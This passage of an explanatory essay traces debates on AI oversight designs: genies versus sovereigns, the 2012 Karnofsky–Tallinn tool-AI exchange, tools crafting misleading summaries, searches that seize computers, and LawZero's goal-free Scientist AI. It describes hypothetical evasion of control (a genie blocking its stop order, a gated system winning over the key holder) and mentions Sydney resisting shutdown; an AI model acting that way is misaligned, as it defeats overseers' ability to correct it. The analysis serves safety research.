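He concludes that the genie is a compromise between the other two, and not necessarily a good one, because it shares many of the disadvantages of both. Yudkowsky is more favourable, arguing that building a genie instead of a sovereign might make the problem extremely hard rather than impossible, since describing one safe task should be easier than describing everything people value. His view assumes that a few limited tasks would be enough to get humanity through the dangerous period. If people needed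 a genie to manage the world indefinitely, its tasks would add up to something close to a sovereign's mandate.

### The line between genie and sovereign

Bostrom says that the difference between a genie and a sovereign is not as deep as it looks, and Grace's summary calls the line between them fine. Bostrom starts from the super-butler and imagines a sovereign whose final goal is to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given it if they had built a genie. It would guess those commands well because it is superintelligent, and it could ask when it was unsure, so in practice it would behave like a genie. Conversely, a superintelligent genie could predict its next command, so it is hard to see what anybody gains by making it wait. Arbital's hierarchy has the same result. At its highest level, the system does what people would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as it is,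 which is a form of indirect normativity.

Bostrom considers the ability to tell a genie to stop a largely illusory advantage, because it works only for benign failures. If carrying out the current command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore the order to stop. Even if its builders had made it unable to disobey, it could still prevent anyone from giving the order. Armstrong's indifference method might remove its incentive to do so, but stopping the genie may not be enough. Yudkowsky points out that an abort button would also have to switch off any machines the genie had built, or they would carry on painting. He suggests allowing only plans that the genie could turn into low-impact ones fairly quickly at any moment.

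The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the argument further in a discussion with Yudkowsky under Arbital's page on task-directed AGI. He imagined a "pseudo-genie" that consults a person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that prediction. Christiano argued that if the original genie is safe, the pseudo-genie can fail catastrophically only by predicting wrongly, and that it doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that people won't order their own deaths.

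He also thought that waiting for real commands would eventually require an impractical number of human decisions. A person making a long-term decision may need advice from other genies, each of which also needs decisions from people. If every decision required three more, five levels of advice would take 243 (3⁵) decisions at the lowest level alone.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was taking the original genie's safety for granted, when achieving it was the hard part. He feared that a system searching for plans people would approve might find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He also thought it more likely than not that full knowledge of human wishes would be much harder to build in than a habit of avoiding side effects and asking about the large ones. The two disagree mainly about how much harm a wrong prediction does. Waiting for a real command adds little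 except delay if most wrong predictions are merely annoying, as Christiano expected. But if some are fatal, the wait gives a person a chance to catch them, subject to all the limits on previews.

How much the wait protects anyone also depends on what causes it. It can be part of the genie's goal, so that after painting the cars the system has no further goal until somebody gives it another command. Or it can be imposed from outside, for example by a switch that cuts the power to the system's arms until somebody turns a key.

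A system with a sovereign's goals could sit behind such a gate, taking commands and pausing after each one. But it would have a reason to use each turn to make the key unnecessary, perhaps by building a machine with its own power supply or by winning over the person who holds the key. A genie whose goal was to wait would still wait if the gate failed. As long as the gate works, the two may look identical to the person giving the commands.

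## Tool AI and the 2012 exchange

Genies and sovereigns have goals, even if the genie's goal is to wait or the sovereign is behind a locked gate. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who had objected to the hostile oracle in a box, asked why a very intelligent program should have goals at all. Most software computes a result and shows it to a person, and he expected more intelligent software to do the same.

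Karnofsky developed the idea of tool AI in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. They were discussing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked on the theory of safe autonomous machines. If Karnofsky was right about how powerful AI would work, much of that theory would be unnecessary.

### A program that scores actions and reports one

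The exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published begins with a phone call. Karnofsky suggested that anyone who could build a computer to calculate the effects of different actions could also have it report those effects instead of acting on them. In a later email he sketched the program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
U = what the user seems to want
for each possible action a:
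    outcome = predict(a, data)
    score = U(outcome)
    remember a if this is the best score so far
report(best a)
```

The first line needs only a human level of understanding. Only `predict` has to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky imagined it as the human method of turning data into predictions, running on better hardware. The data and the list of actions never change. `report` displays the winning action in steps, with forecasts the user can explore, much as Google Maps displays a route.

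Tallinn objected that somebody could turn this program into an agent by adding a short "master program", which would query it, carry out the answer and repeat. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool itself has no goal involving oxygen, but the two programs together would pursue this one relentlessly. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be easy, and that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious owner. But he didn't think research on giving machines good goals would help, because an owner like that wouldn't use it.

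Tallinn was also worried about `predict`. Suppose somebody asks a hard question, such as the famous computer science problem of whether P equals NP. A system powerful enough to answer it might do better with more computing power, and he asked what would stop it from getting that power in a harmful way. Karnofsky replied that a program has to be able to estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do when they imagine things. He saw `predict` as only a formula that turned data into a prediction, with no point at which it could interfere with the world.

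That is true of the program he wrote, which contains no instruction to acquire anything. But Tallinn complained that `predict` had come to hide all the potential problems. The sketch shows that a tool is possible if a fixed calculation can make superhuman predictions on any subject, but it gives no evidence that one can.

By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky had narrowed their disagreement to a probability. Tallinn argued that the tool would make the institute's work irrelevant only if the first general AI was a tool, it had no side effects, and nobody could use it to create a different sort of AI. He put the chance of all three below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. He took Karnofsky's figure to be at least 99%, and Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. To reach 99%, each condition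 would have to be about 99.7% likely given the ones before it. That is very hard to justify for the last condition, which depends on what people would choose to do with a powerful machine.

### "Report" in place of "execute"

Karnofsky made the argument public in May 2012, in a long critique of the institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part about tools. He wrote that Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. One could invent a utility function that fits the program's behaviour, as one could for any behaviour, but the program isn't driven by that function, so it has no reason to trick anybody.

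He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation in a user-friendly way, including the action's likely intermediate results and other options that scored well. He thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software and then write whichever second step they liked.

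Karnofsky's tool had no motivations, so it was neither trapped nor inclined to help. He distinguished it from two kinds of oracle. The first is a hostile machine confined to a box. The second has a utility function carefully designed to motivate helpful answers, and he suspected that designing such a function would be about as hard as making an autonomous machine safe.

This proposal combines two restrictions, and a program could meet one without the other. Deleting "execute" limits what the program can output, as a box does. The claim that the program has no reason to deceive depends on how it selects its reports, and a program that can only display text might still choose the text for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool avoids this only if somebody can write an instruction for `report` that describes the calculation and does nothing else.

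He also answered three objections that he had met in conversation:

- Some people thought that a tool would have to go out and collect data. He replied that it would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain to its users what to collect and why.
- Others expected general AI to emerge from a program that rewrote its own code, and expected such a program to be an agent. He thought that a tool could take part in a process of improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.
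- Still others predicted that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory, so the sensible precaution was security against reckless people.

The reply about rivals is effective against the institute, but it also weakens the case for tools a good deal. If people have strong reasons to build agents, a tool's safety doesn't protect anyone from the agents that others build.

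### Whether answering a question takes a goal

The closest thing to a public discussion of tools that Karnofsky could find was a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought the idea that a machine could answer questions without having any goals seemed plausible only because people don't notice the goals behind their own answers. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they wanted to answer, and they used a watch they had decided to buy.

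He argued that a machine that gives superhuman answers has to decide what to investigate and how to think about it, and then find one good answer among a vast number of bad ones. It may also have to improve its own code. Random processes would almost never produce these results, so something must be steering the machine towards them. He considered any steering process that powerful dangerous to be near, whether or not one calls it a goal.

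Karnofsky found the argument vague, and it seems to prove less than Yudkowsky wanted. A program that sorts a pack of cards hits a tiny target, the one correct order among about 8 × 10⁶⁷, but has no preference about anything outside the pack. Answering a question requires a criterion for good answers, and that criterion need not involve the state of the world. The argument is stronger when the machine must also choose its own methods, because getting more data or computers may then count as a better way to find the answer.

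Yudkowsky drew a similar line in an October 2013 conversation about the institute's strategy, published online by Open Philanthropy, though the participants were not discussing tools. He said that designers could be less strict about components that form beliefs than about those that directly produce policies for action, and he was most nervous about policies for changing the system's own code. He was basically happy to put a well-understood statistical vision program into a safe design. But he said this applied to algorithms at their present power, and that he would worry much more about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

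### Four parts that nobody had explained

Yudkowsky replied to the critique in the summer of 2012, with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and the researcher Carl Shulman. He mainly objected that the English phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. Nobody had explained how the tool would do the four things the pseudocode relied on: understand what its user wanted, model the consequences of actions, find a good plan and explain that plan to the user.

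His most damaging objection to the 2011 sketch is about planning. The program tries every possible action, which is impractical for any interesting problem. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A real planner has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on which plans its shortcuts lead it to as well as on what the user asked for.

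Yudkowsky also doubted that a tool could do enough by running human foresight on faster hardware. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. They succeeded by studying the structure of the puzzle and building a program that worked in a way no human brain does. To surpass them, a tool would have to do original research and write new software. It could still only display its results, but it would no longer resemble the simple, fixed calculation that had made the idea look safe.

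Explaining a plan is difficult for a different reason. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reasoning is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Any summary has to leave out nearly all of it, so some rule has to determine what to include.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how a reasonable rule could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that there is no cure and forecasts, with a stated reliability of 99.999%, that the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The report was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. A rule that rewarded good outcomes instead of accuracy might favour a false report that led the patient towards whatever the tool classed as good. If that were the patient's happiness, the tool might talk the patient into taking drugs.

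In this example the tool has to score its report by what the patient does next. Karnofsky's program finishes scoring before it reports anything, so it doesn't do this. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the program contains no definition of a good report, and that the obvious definitions of "user-friendly" all refer to how the user reacts.

He also argued that a tool and an agent would be far more alike inside than outside. Each needs a model of the world, a planner and a way to identify its user within that model, so people who knew how to make one safe would know most of what they needed for the other. He compared this to an expert who uses machine learning to sell oranges and could also use it to sell bananas. Muehlhauser later made the same point, saying that assessing the tool approach was part of the job for which the institute wanted to train people. This is a good answer to the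 charge that the institute's work would be wasted, but a weaker one on safety, because changing one line of the pseudocode barely alters the program's internals but greatly changes what it can do.

Karnofsky had called tool AI the natural default, but Yudkowsky's counterexamples are convincing. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and computers reallocate memory without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programs that advise people are just the ones people notice. Yudkowsky also didn't see why the institute should have discussed tools sooner, since AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't thought of them as the obvious way to make AI safe.

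The exchange continued in the comments, where Karnofsky proposed a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner that maximises its reward. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI only predicts its own future inputs, by combining the forecasts of an enormous number of possible programs. He argued that nobody could say which part of which program represented a person or a cancer cell, so there would be nothing meaningful to display. Karnofsky replied that engineers had often built clear interfaces for calculations that no person could follow. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to interpret than a map.

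### When the summary is the hard part

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong tested Karnofsky's two steps on an example in which people ask a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. The tool's list begins with killing everybody by plague, then by nuclear weapons, then by tiny robots. The list is useful because people can see that the tool has misinterpreted the request and can correct it, whereas an agent with the same misinterpretation would have started on the plague.

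But a real list would be harder to read, because its entries would look more like "fund this laboratory and send this email to that politician", and people could judge them only by the tool's summary of what would follow. Armstrong concluded that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem. If the tool counted a summary as good when people in the future would agree with it, a plan that rewired people's brains to make them agree would score very well. People can't avoid this by comparing sample summaries and picking the best ones, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. Armstrong thought that training the tool on toy problems and making spot checks would be better than nothing but hardly enough.

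Armstrong then argued that plans would be selected for their appeal. A plan to kill people one at a time would score low, because the tool would predict that its users would become suspicious after the second death and stop. Plans would score well if people couldn't stop them, or wouldn't want to until it was too late. Many of these plans would also use the most powerful resource available, the tool itself, by bringing people back for more advice or having them turn it into an agent. Armstrong found more problems than he had expected. He came to think that the tool was only slightly safer than a free agent, and that an oracle was the more sensible design to study.

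### Searching for a plan or for a message

Armstrong assumes that the tool takes people's reactions into account when it scores a plan. The pseudocode doesn't settle this. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that `predict` might forecast what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the computer displays it. Grace turned the same distinction into a safety proposal in 2014, in her reading group. Let V(a) be the value, by the user's own criterion, of people carrying out plan *a*, and let P(a | m) be the probability that they carry it out after reading message *m*. The program can then search for either of two things:

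- a plan, by maximising V(a)
- a message, by maximising Σ P(a | m) × V(a)

Suppose a factory manager asks how to make as many paperclips as possible, and the plan that would make the most involves melting down the town's water pipes.

| What the screen shows | Paperclips if carried out (millions) | Chance that the manager does it | Expected paperclips (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account of melting the pipes | 100 | 1% | 1 |
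| Honest account of buying a second machine | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| The pipe plan, described as "recycling surplus metal" | 100 | 90% | 90 |

A search for messages selects the misleading description, whereas a search for plans selects the pipes because they score 100 rather than 60. A disguise would add nothing to a plan's score, so the manager reads an honest account, refuses and asks a better question. Grace warned that people might still miss what was wrong with a plan, but the search would at least not have selected the plan for hiding the fault.

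This answers a large part of Armstrong's argument, but to ignore people's reactions, the program has to assume that they will carry out every step of any plan, even the horrible ones. That assumption does little harm for a short task. But for a plan that takes ten years and needs thousands of people to cooperate, the program would forecast a world of perfectly obedient humans, which could be as misleading as a counterfactual oracle's forecast for a world in which nobody reads it. The distinction is also easy to lose in training. If developers adjust a tool according to whether its users accept its recommendations, they train it to search for messages, whatever the original program searched for.

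### Searches that turn into agents

Bostrom discussed tool AI in his book after this exchange, and his argument doesn't depend on the wording of the tool's report. Ordinary software is predictable because programmers spell out its steps. As programs improve, people increasingly state only what would count as a solution and let the program search for one. He thought a powerful enough search could go wrong in two places.

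A search process may find a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. Bostrom's examples come from experiments in which computers evolved electronic circuits. In one, researchers wanted an oscillator but had left out a component that seemed indispensable. The search produced a circuit that worked as a crude radio and picked up a signal from nearby personal computers, though the researchers had given it no information about them.

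The search itself may also become dangerous before it returns an answer. A sophisticated program will plan its search, for instance by deciding which data to gather and how to use its computing power. If it rates these plans by how likely they are to produce a solution in time, a plan that starts by seizing more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt could score highly. The program can find such plans only once it is intelligent enough, so early versions would show no sign of the danger. Bostrom concluded that it might be safer to build an agent on purpose than to have one emerge by accident.

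Grace questioned whether a very capable tool had to be a search of this sort. A program might be told what its user intends to do and describe the main consequences. It would pick an improbably good description from a huge number of possible ones, but it would select for accuracy rather than for effects on the world. It might also compute the description directly, without generating and comparing many candidates. A member of her group added that he could pause a conventional search program halfway through and predict its next steps exactly, without knowing what it would eventually find.

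A search can go wrong while it runs only if it also includes actions outside the calculation, predicts that they would help and can carry them out. A chess program never evaluates buying another computer, because its search covers only chess moves. A general research program might evaluate it, and if the program can also send messages or run code over a network, it could buy one. Bostrom's second danger is therefore smaller for a program with fixed data and hardware, as Karnofsky specified, but these are limits on action, like those a box provides.

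In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern says that the idea of an agent emerging inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw GPT-3. GPT-3 was a language model trained only to predict text, but it was good at playing the part of agents because much of its training text described or recorded what agents do.

### Competition between tools and agents

Gwern mainly argues that people will prefer agents even if tools are safer. One reason is speed. Suppose a program needs 50 minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs ten minutes to approve it. If the program becomes 50 times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 11, and the person accounts for 91% of it. Speeding up the program further can't bring the total below ten minutes. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person, and a trading firm that requires human approval will lose to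 one that doesn't.

The person may also stop adding anything to the decision. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and had the computer check for blunders. Later players mostly chose among moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. At that stage human approval no longer works as a check, though a plan for a hospital may lack the clear measure of success that chess has.

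Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem. He cites many programs that learn better by making their own choices, such as which parts of an image to examine or which examples to study next. But these choices serve to produce a better answer, and a program that makes them may still not select its outputs for their effects on the world, so it need not be an agent in the sense used here. These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that a good answerer has to steer its own thinking more than they support the claim that it needs goals about anything else. Such a program is more like an agent when its choices include experimenting on real people or buying computing time.

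Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is less harmless than he thought. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow such services that the advice changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. If developers tune a map service on the travel times of drivers who followed it, they start to select its routes for their effects on the world, even though the service still only reports routes and doesn't execute them.

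In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead forecast that advanced AI would be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. Some services would design and test new ones, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system pursuing a long-term goal. People could still build broad agents, but they would not need them to get superhuman abilities. In his view, safety comes partly from dividing the work and partly from giving each service only what its task requires.

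By late 2026 the market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted. Developers sell their strongest models as agents, which write and run software or work through long jobs on a computer, often for hours and with little supervision. The kind of master program Tallinn described is now an ordinary product. These agents also partly fit Drexler's picture, since each typically receives one job, finishes it and stops, and companies often split a large project among many of them. But the same general model usually does all of these jobs, whereas Drexler expected many specialised systems. People still use the same models as tools when they ask for a translation or an explanation, so whether a model is a tool often depends on what its user has connected it to.

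### Later verdicts

Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He gave his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning had made it look easier and quicker to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Together with deep learning, it had also made programs far less transparent than he had expected. He had considered both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, but now thought the approach was more likely to prove infeasible.

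In 2012 he had also guessed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they knew of a strong argument against it, perhaps the one about tools. When *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researchers reply with that argument, and he became less confident that the argument mattered. However, the researchers' silence is weak evidence about whether tools would be safe.

A few weeks after GPT-4's release, West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers who had been right, and their answers varied widely. JP Addison thought that both sides had been fairly wrong. He said the new systems were much more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, but also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had assumed such ability would require agency. Oliver Habryka disagreed, noting that the models learn by predicting people, who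 are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of having it shut down.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought it was already clear that AI was heading towards agents. He said that, barring a coordinated slowdown, he would count himself very wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete after five more years and could not take long series of actions on their own. The systems passed his threshold more than a year before that deadline.

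Another reader, RobertM, considered the distinction irrelevant to safety. He argued that a plan better than any human plan has to steer the future towards a narrow target, and that it makes little difference whether the machine or a person carries it out. That seems too strong, because if the machine has really selected the plan by the user's criterion, the person can still refuse to melt the water pipes. But his argument is a fair warning about plans that nobody can check.

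In LessWrong comments on a copy of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one reader credited Karnofsky with a prediction that partly anticipated generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end. Another argued that the old fears about literal-minded machines had aged badly. This reader said that a robot running a language model, told to fill a cauldron, would probably fill it and stop without flooding the room, even though nobody had written a utility function for cauldrons, because the model had learned enough common sense from human text to interpret the request.

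Karnofsky was therefore right that very capable systems could exist without an obvious overall goal, and for several years the most impressive ones did little except answer questions. He also expected that people would be able to read the reasoning behind the answers and would remain content with reports, and Yudkowsky was right to disagree on both points. But the systems that appeared owed much of their ability to predicting text, which gave them a fair grasp of what their users meant before anyone had specified it.

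### How "tool" changed its meaning

In the 2012 exchange, "tool" meant a program without motivation. Such a program could know everything and still count as a tool, as long as it only reported its conclusions. Bostrom defines a tool as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour, which keeps the 2012 meaning but also covers systems that develop goals nobody designed.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, used the term differently in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He is most concerned about machines that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he recommends building tools instead, meaning systems limited in at least one of the three. A program that predicts protein shapes may be far better than any scientist at that task, but it is a tool because it can do nothing else. A chatbot with broad knowledge is a tool as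 long as a person decides what happens after each reply.

Aguirre limits what a system can do but not what goals it has. A self-driving car chooses its movements for their effects on the world, so Karnofsky would have called it an agent, but by Aguirre's definition it is a tool because it can only drive. A system with bad goals would also count as a tool if it were weak or narrow enough. Developers can turn one of Aguirre's tools into something else without changing its goals, for example by letting a chatbot that used to wait for approval work on its own for a week.

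## Predictors trained to have no goals

Karnofsky's tool had no goals because he imagined it as a short program with no instructions to pursue any. Developers now train their systems on data instead of writing out every step, so anyone hoping to build such a tool must explain how training could produce a system without goals. The most developed attempt is the Scientist AI, a design by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in 2025.

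Bengio believes that both main stages of training give today's models goals that nobody chose. The models first learn to imitate text by people, who write with their own purposes, and then to give answers that people approve of. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training a model to please means training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. The Scientist AI would learn only to estimate how likely things are.

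### The 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the available data and gives each a weight. An inference machine estimates the probability of any answer to any question, using all the theories in proportion to their weights. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of other, less trustworthy AIs.

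Bengio and colleagues accepted that agency might emerge by accident even in a system that only answers questions. For example, a system whose goal was long-run forecast accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. They gave several reasons to expect that their own system would not.

Training would use a fixed dataset. The system could improve its score only by changing its own parameters, because nothing it did to the outside world would alter the data. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

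The predictor also would not be free to choose among answers, because the data and the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data) fix one correct probability for each question. Contradictory questions are an exception. The probability of y given x is P(x and y) / P(x), which becomes 0/0 if x is impossible, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. A hidden agent could then pick whichever answer served it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions whose premise is impossible or nearly so.

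This is in tension with another of their safeguards, asking about an imagined world where the answer has no influence, because such a world may itself contradict the data. They saw the problem and suggested having a second copy of the system check whether releasing the answer might do harm.

A theory might also explain the data while containing a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to make such theories less likely, because it assigns lower probability to longer theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent make it 1,024 times less likely. The penalty may be smaller than this, though, because a good theory of the world already has to describe people who plan and deceive, and a hidden agenda could reuse that description. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of hidden agendas needs more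 research.

### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

LawZero's overview of March 2026 explains what the design is supposed to leave out. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into three parts, which the 2025 proposal had already adapted from work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
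- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness each come in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it has a lot of all three. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. In Bostrom's terms, limiting affordances is capability control. Removing goals is an extreme form of motivation selection, because the builders don't have to find a safe goal if the system has none. They don't use stunting, because it would limit the system's intelligence.

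In principle, removing any one part should prevent most of the danger, and LawZero limits two, affordances and goals, for redundancy. But an answer that people act on is also an affordance, because it gives the predictor a way to affect the world, and a useful predictor will give many such answers. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the lack of goals.

Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness precisely enough to apply the definition to training. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs, and its score depends only on the probability it assigned to the correct labels. It has no preference between cats and dogs, but it would have one if its developers counted every mistake about dogs twice. Similarly, a language model that only predicts text has no goals as a predictor, but developers can give it some through instructions or reinforcement learning.

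An estimator that produces only probabilities cannot generate new hypotheses, so the design adds a separate generator to produce them. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to checking a proof from somebody you don't trust.

### Rewriting text by source

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* turns these ideas into a mathematical design, in which the estimator becomes the "Predictor" and the generator the "Explainer". Its first step, called contextualization, rewrites the training text so that every statement in it is true. It records most text as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time, since it is true that the source made the claim even if the claim is false. It states something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the result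 of a computation or a proven statement.

| Original | Record in the training data | Left for the predictor to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025 | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
| "Red is the best color" | A named person said this | What that person likes, and why they said so |
| A thermometer reading of 21°C | The thermometer read 21°C | What caused the reading |

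The advantage shows up when many people repeat a falsehood. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true after somebody has made it:

new odds = old odds × P(record | claim true) / P(record | claim false)

To update the odds of a claim, multiply them by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a surveyor who is right nine times out of ten reports that a field slopes north, this ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, and even odds become 9 to 1. The Flat Earth Society would publish its claim whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even if the society publishes a million copies. But each copy in the training data would make a model trained to predict the next word more likely to write that the Earth is flat.

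Most of the data would consist of reported claims, so the predictor might get little training on plain factual statements. The design therefore requires the Explainer to consider "the claim is true" as a possible cause whenever a record reports a claim. The predictor then has to estimate the probability of that cause and of others, such as a wish to deceive. When users ask a question in the factual form, they should get the predictor's own estimate rather than an imitation of what a person would say.

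### Training towards a posterior

The predictor's target for each question is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after combining the prior with the evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here x is the context of the question, y is the statement in doubt, P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the set of n rewritten records. The training objective, J, measures how far the predictor's answers are from this target, and is zero only if the two match on every question. The predictor starts from random parameters, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

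For a hard question, the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets of statements. Users can read the statements, so they have some chance of noticing strange reasoning.

The predictor in this design is "honest" only in the sense that it reports the posterior without regard to the report's effects. It can still be wrong, because the posterior depends on limited data. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but better data are needed to bring the posterior closer to the truth.

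In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained how much honesty he expects from a predictor. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. He imagines a predictor that labels statements true, false or unknown. With enough data and computation, people could trust its "true" and "false" labels, but it might label a statement "unknown" even when it has worked out the answer internally. He considers this sufficient for a safety check, since operators can refuse any action that the predictor does not confidently label safe.

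Because it is rarely certain whether future harm will occur, Bengio rephrases the question as one about probability. Whether a dam will fail is not yet settled, but the statement "the posterior probability that the dam will fail is between 90% and 95%" is already true or false, and a powerful enough predictor could work out which.

These guarantees apply only in the limit of infinite training, and only to the kinds of question that people usually ask. After finite training, the predictor may still be confidently wrong on some rare questions.

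### Training signals that consequence invariance forbids

Training is consequence invariant when no training signal depends on the effects of the system's predictions on the world, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. On this point it is stricter than MONA, which lets an overseer reward an action for its expected later benefits.

The free concert from earlier gives an example of a forbidden signal. Suppose one version of the predictor announces an attendance of 100 and another announces 120. If the developers try each version at a real concert and keep the more accurate one, they keep the version that announces 120, because its forecast is self-fulfilling. The rule forbids this test, even though the test rewards only accuracy. The developers may instead compare the versions on fixed records of past concerts. If nobody published forecasts for those concerts, the version that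 predicts 100 is more accurate.

The predictor may still answer questions about consequences, such as how many people will come if the organisers announce 120. The developers may also use the attendance at later concerts as data in a new training run, as long as nobody selects a predictor for having influenced that attendance.

Because the rule covers the choice between versions, it also forbids the kind of outer loop that made Krueger's short-sighted learners cooperate. But it would be hard to follow for long, because few companies would ignore how their last release had performed when they designed the next one.

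*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also defines the property formally. Take any relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where Qₜ is the predictor after t steps and ν gives the probability of each update. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike.

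To see what this symmetry would prevent in a finished predictor, imagine a counter that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right each turn. The predictor announces the chance of a move to the right, and any figure it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of moving the counter to +10 would announce 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. This breaks the symmetry between left and right. The predictor announces 75% at +3, so the symmetry requires it to announce 25% at −3, but it announces 75% there too. A predictor that respects the symmetry therefore cannot steer towards +10 from every position.

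The predictor could still steer towards 0, because that plan is its own mirror image. The LawZero team acknowledge this limitation and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express. Most things a dangerous system might want, such as control of a data centre, have no obvious mirror image. The plain ban on certain training signals seems easier to apply than the formal definition, and the team have not yet worked out exactly how the two are related.

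### Withholding dangerous answers

A separate layer of ordinary code decides whether to release each answer. People first specify a harmful event, H. The code then asks the predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it says nothing. It compares these as log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

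Suppose the threshold α is 1 and the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent. An answer that raises the chance to 0.2% increases the log-odds by 0.69, so the code releases it. One that raises the chance to 0.3% increases the log-odds by 1.10, so the code withholds it.

This layer does have a goal, but its designers have written it down where others can inspect it. The comparison also assumes that silence is safe, which would be false if people living below a dam were waiting for a warning. The design leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

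Fornasiere and colleagues would further restrict public users to factual questions, with none about how people or other agents would behave. Otherwise, somebody could get instructions for making a drug by asking what an expert chemist would do.

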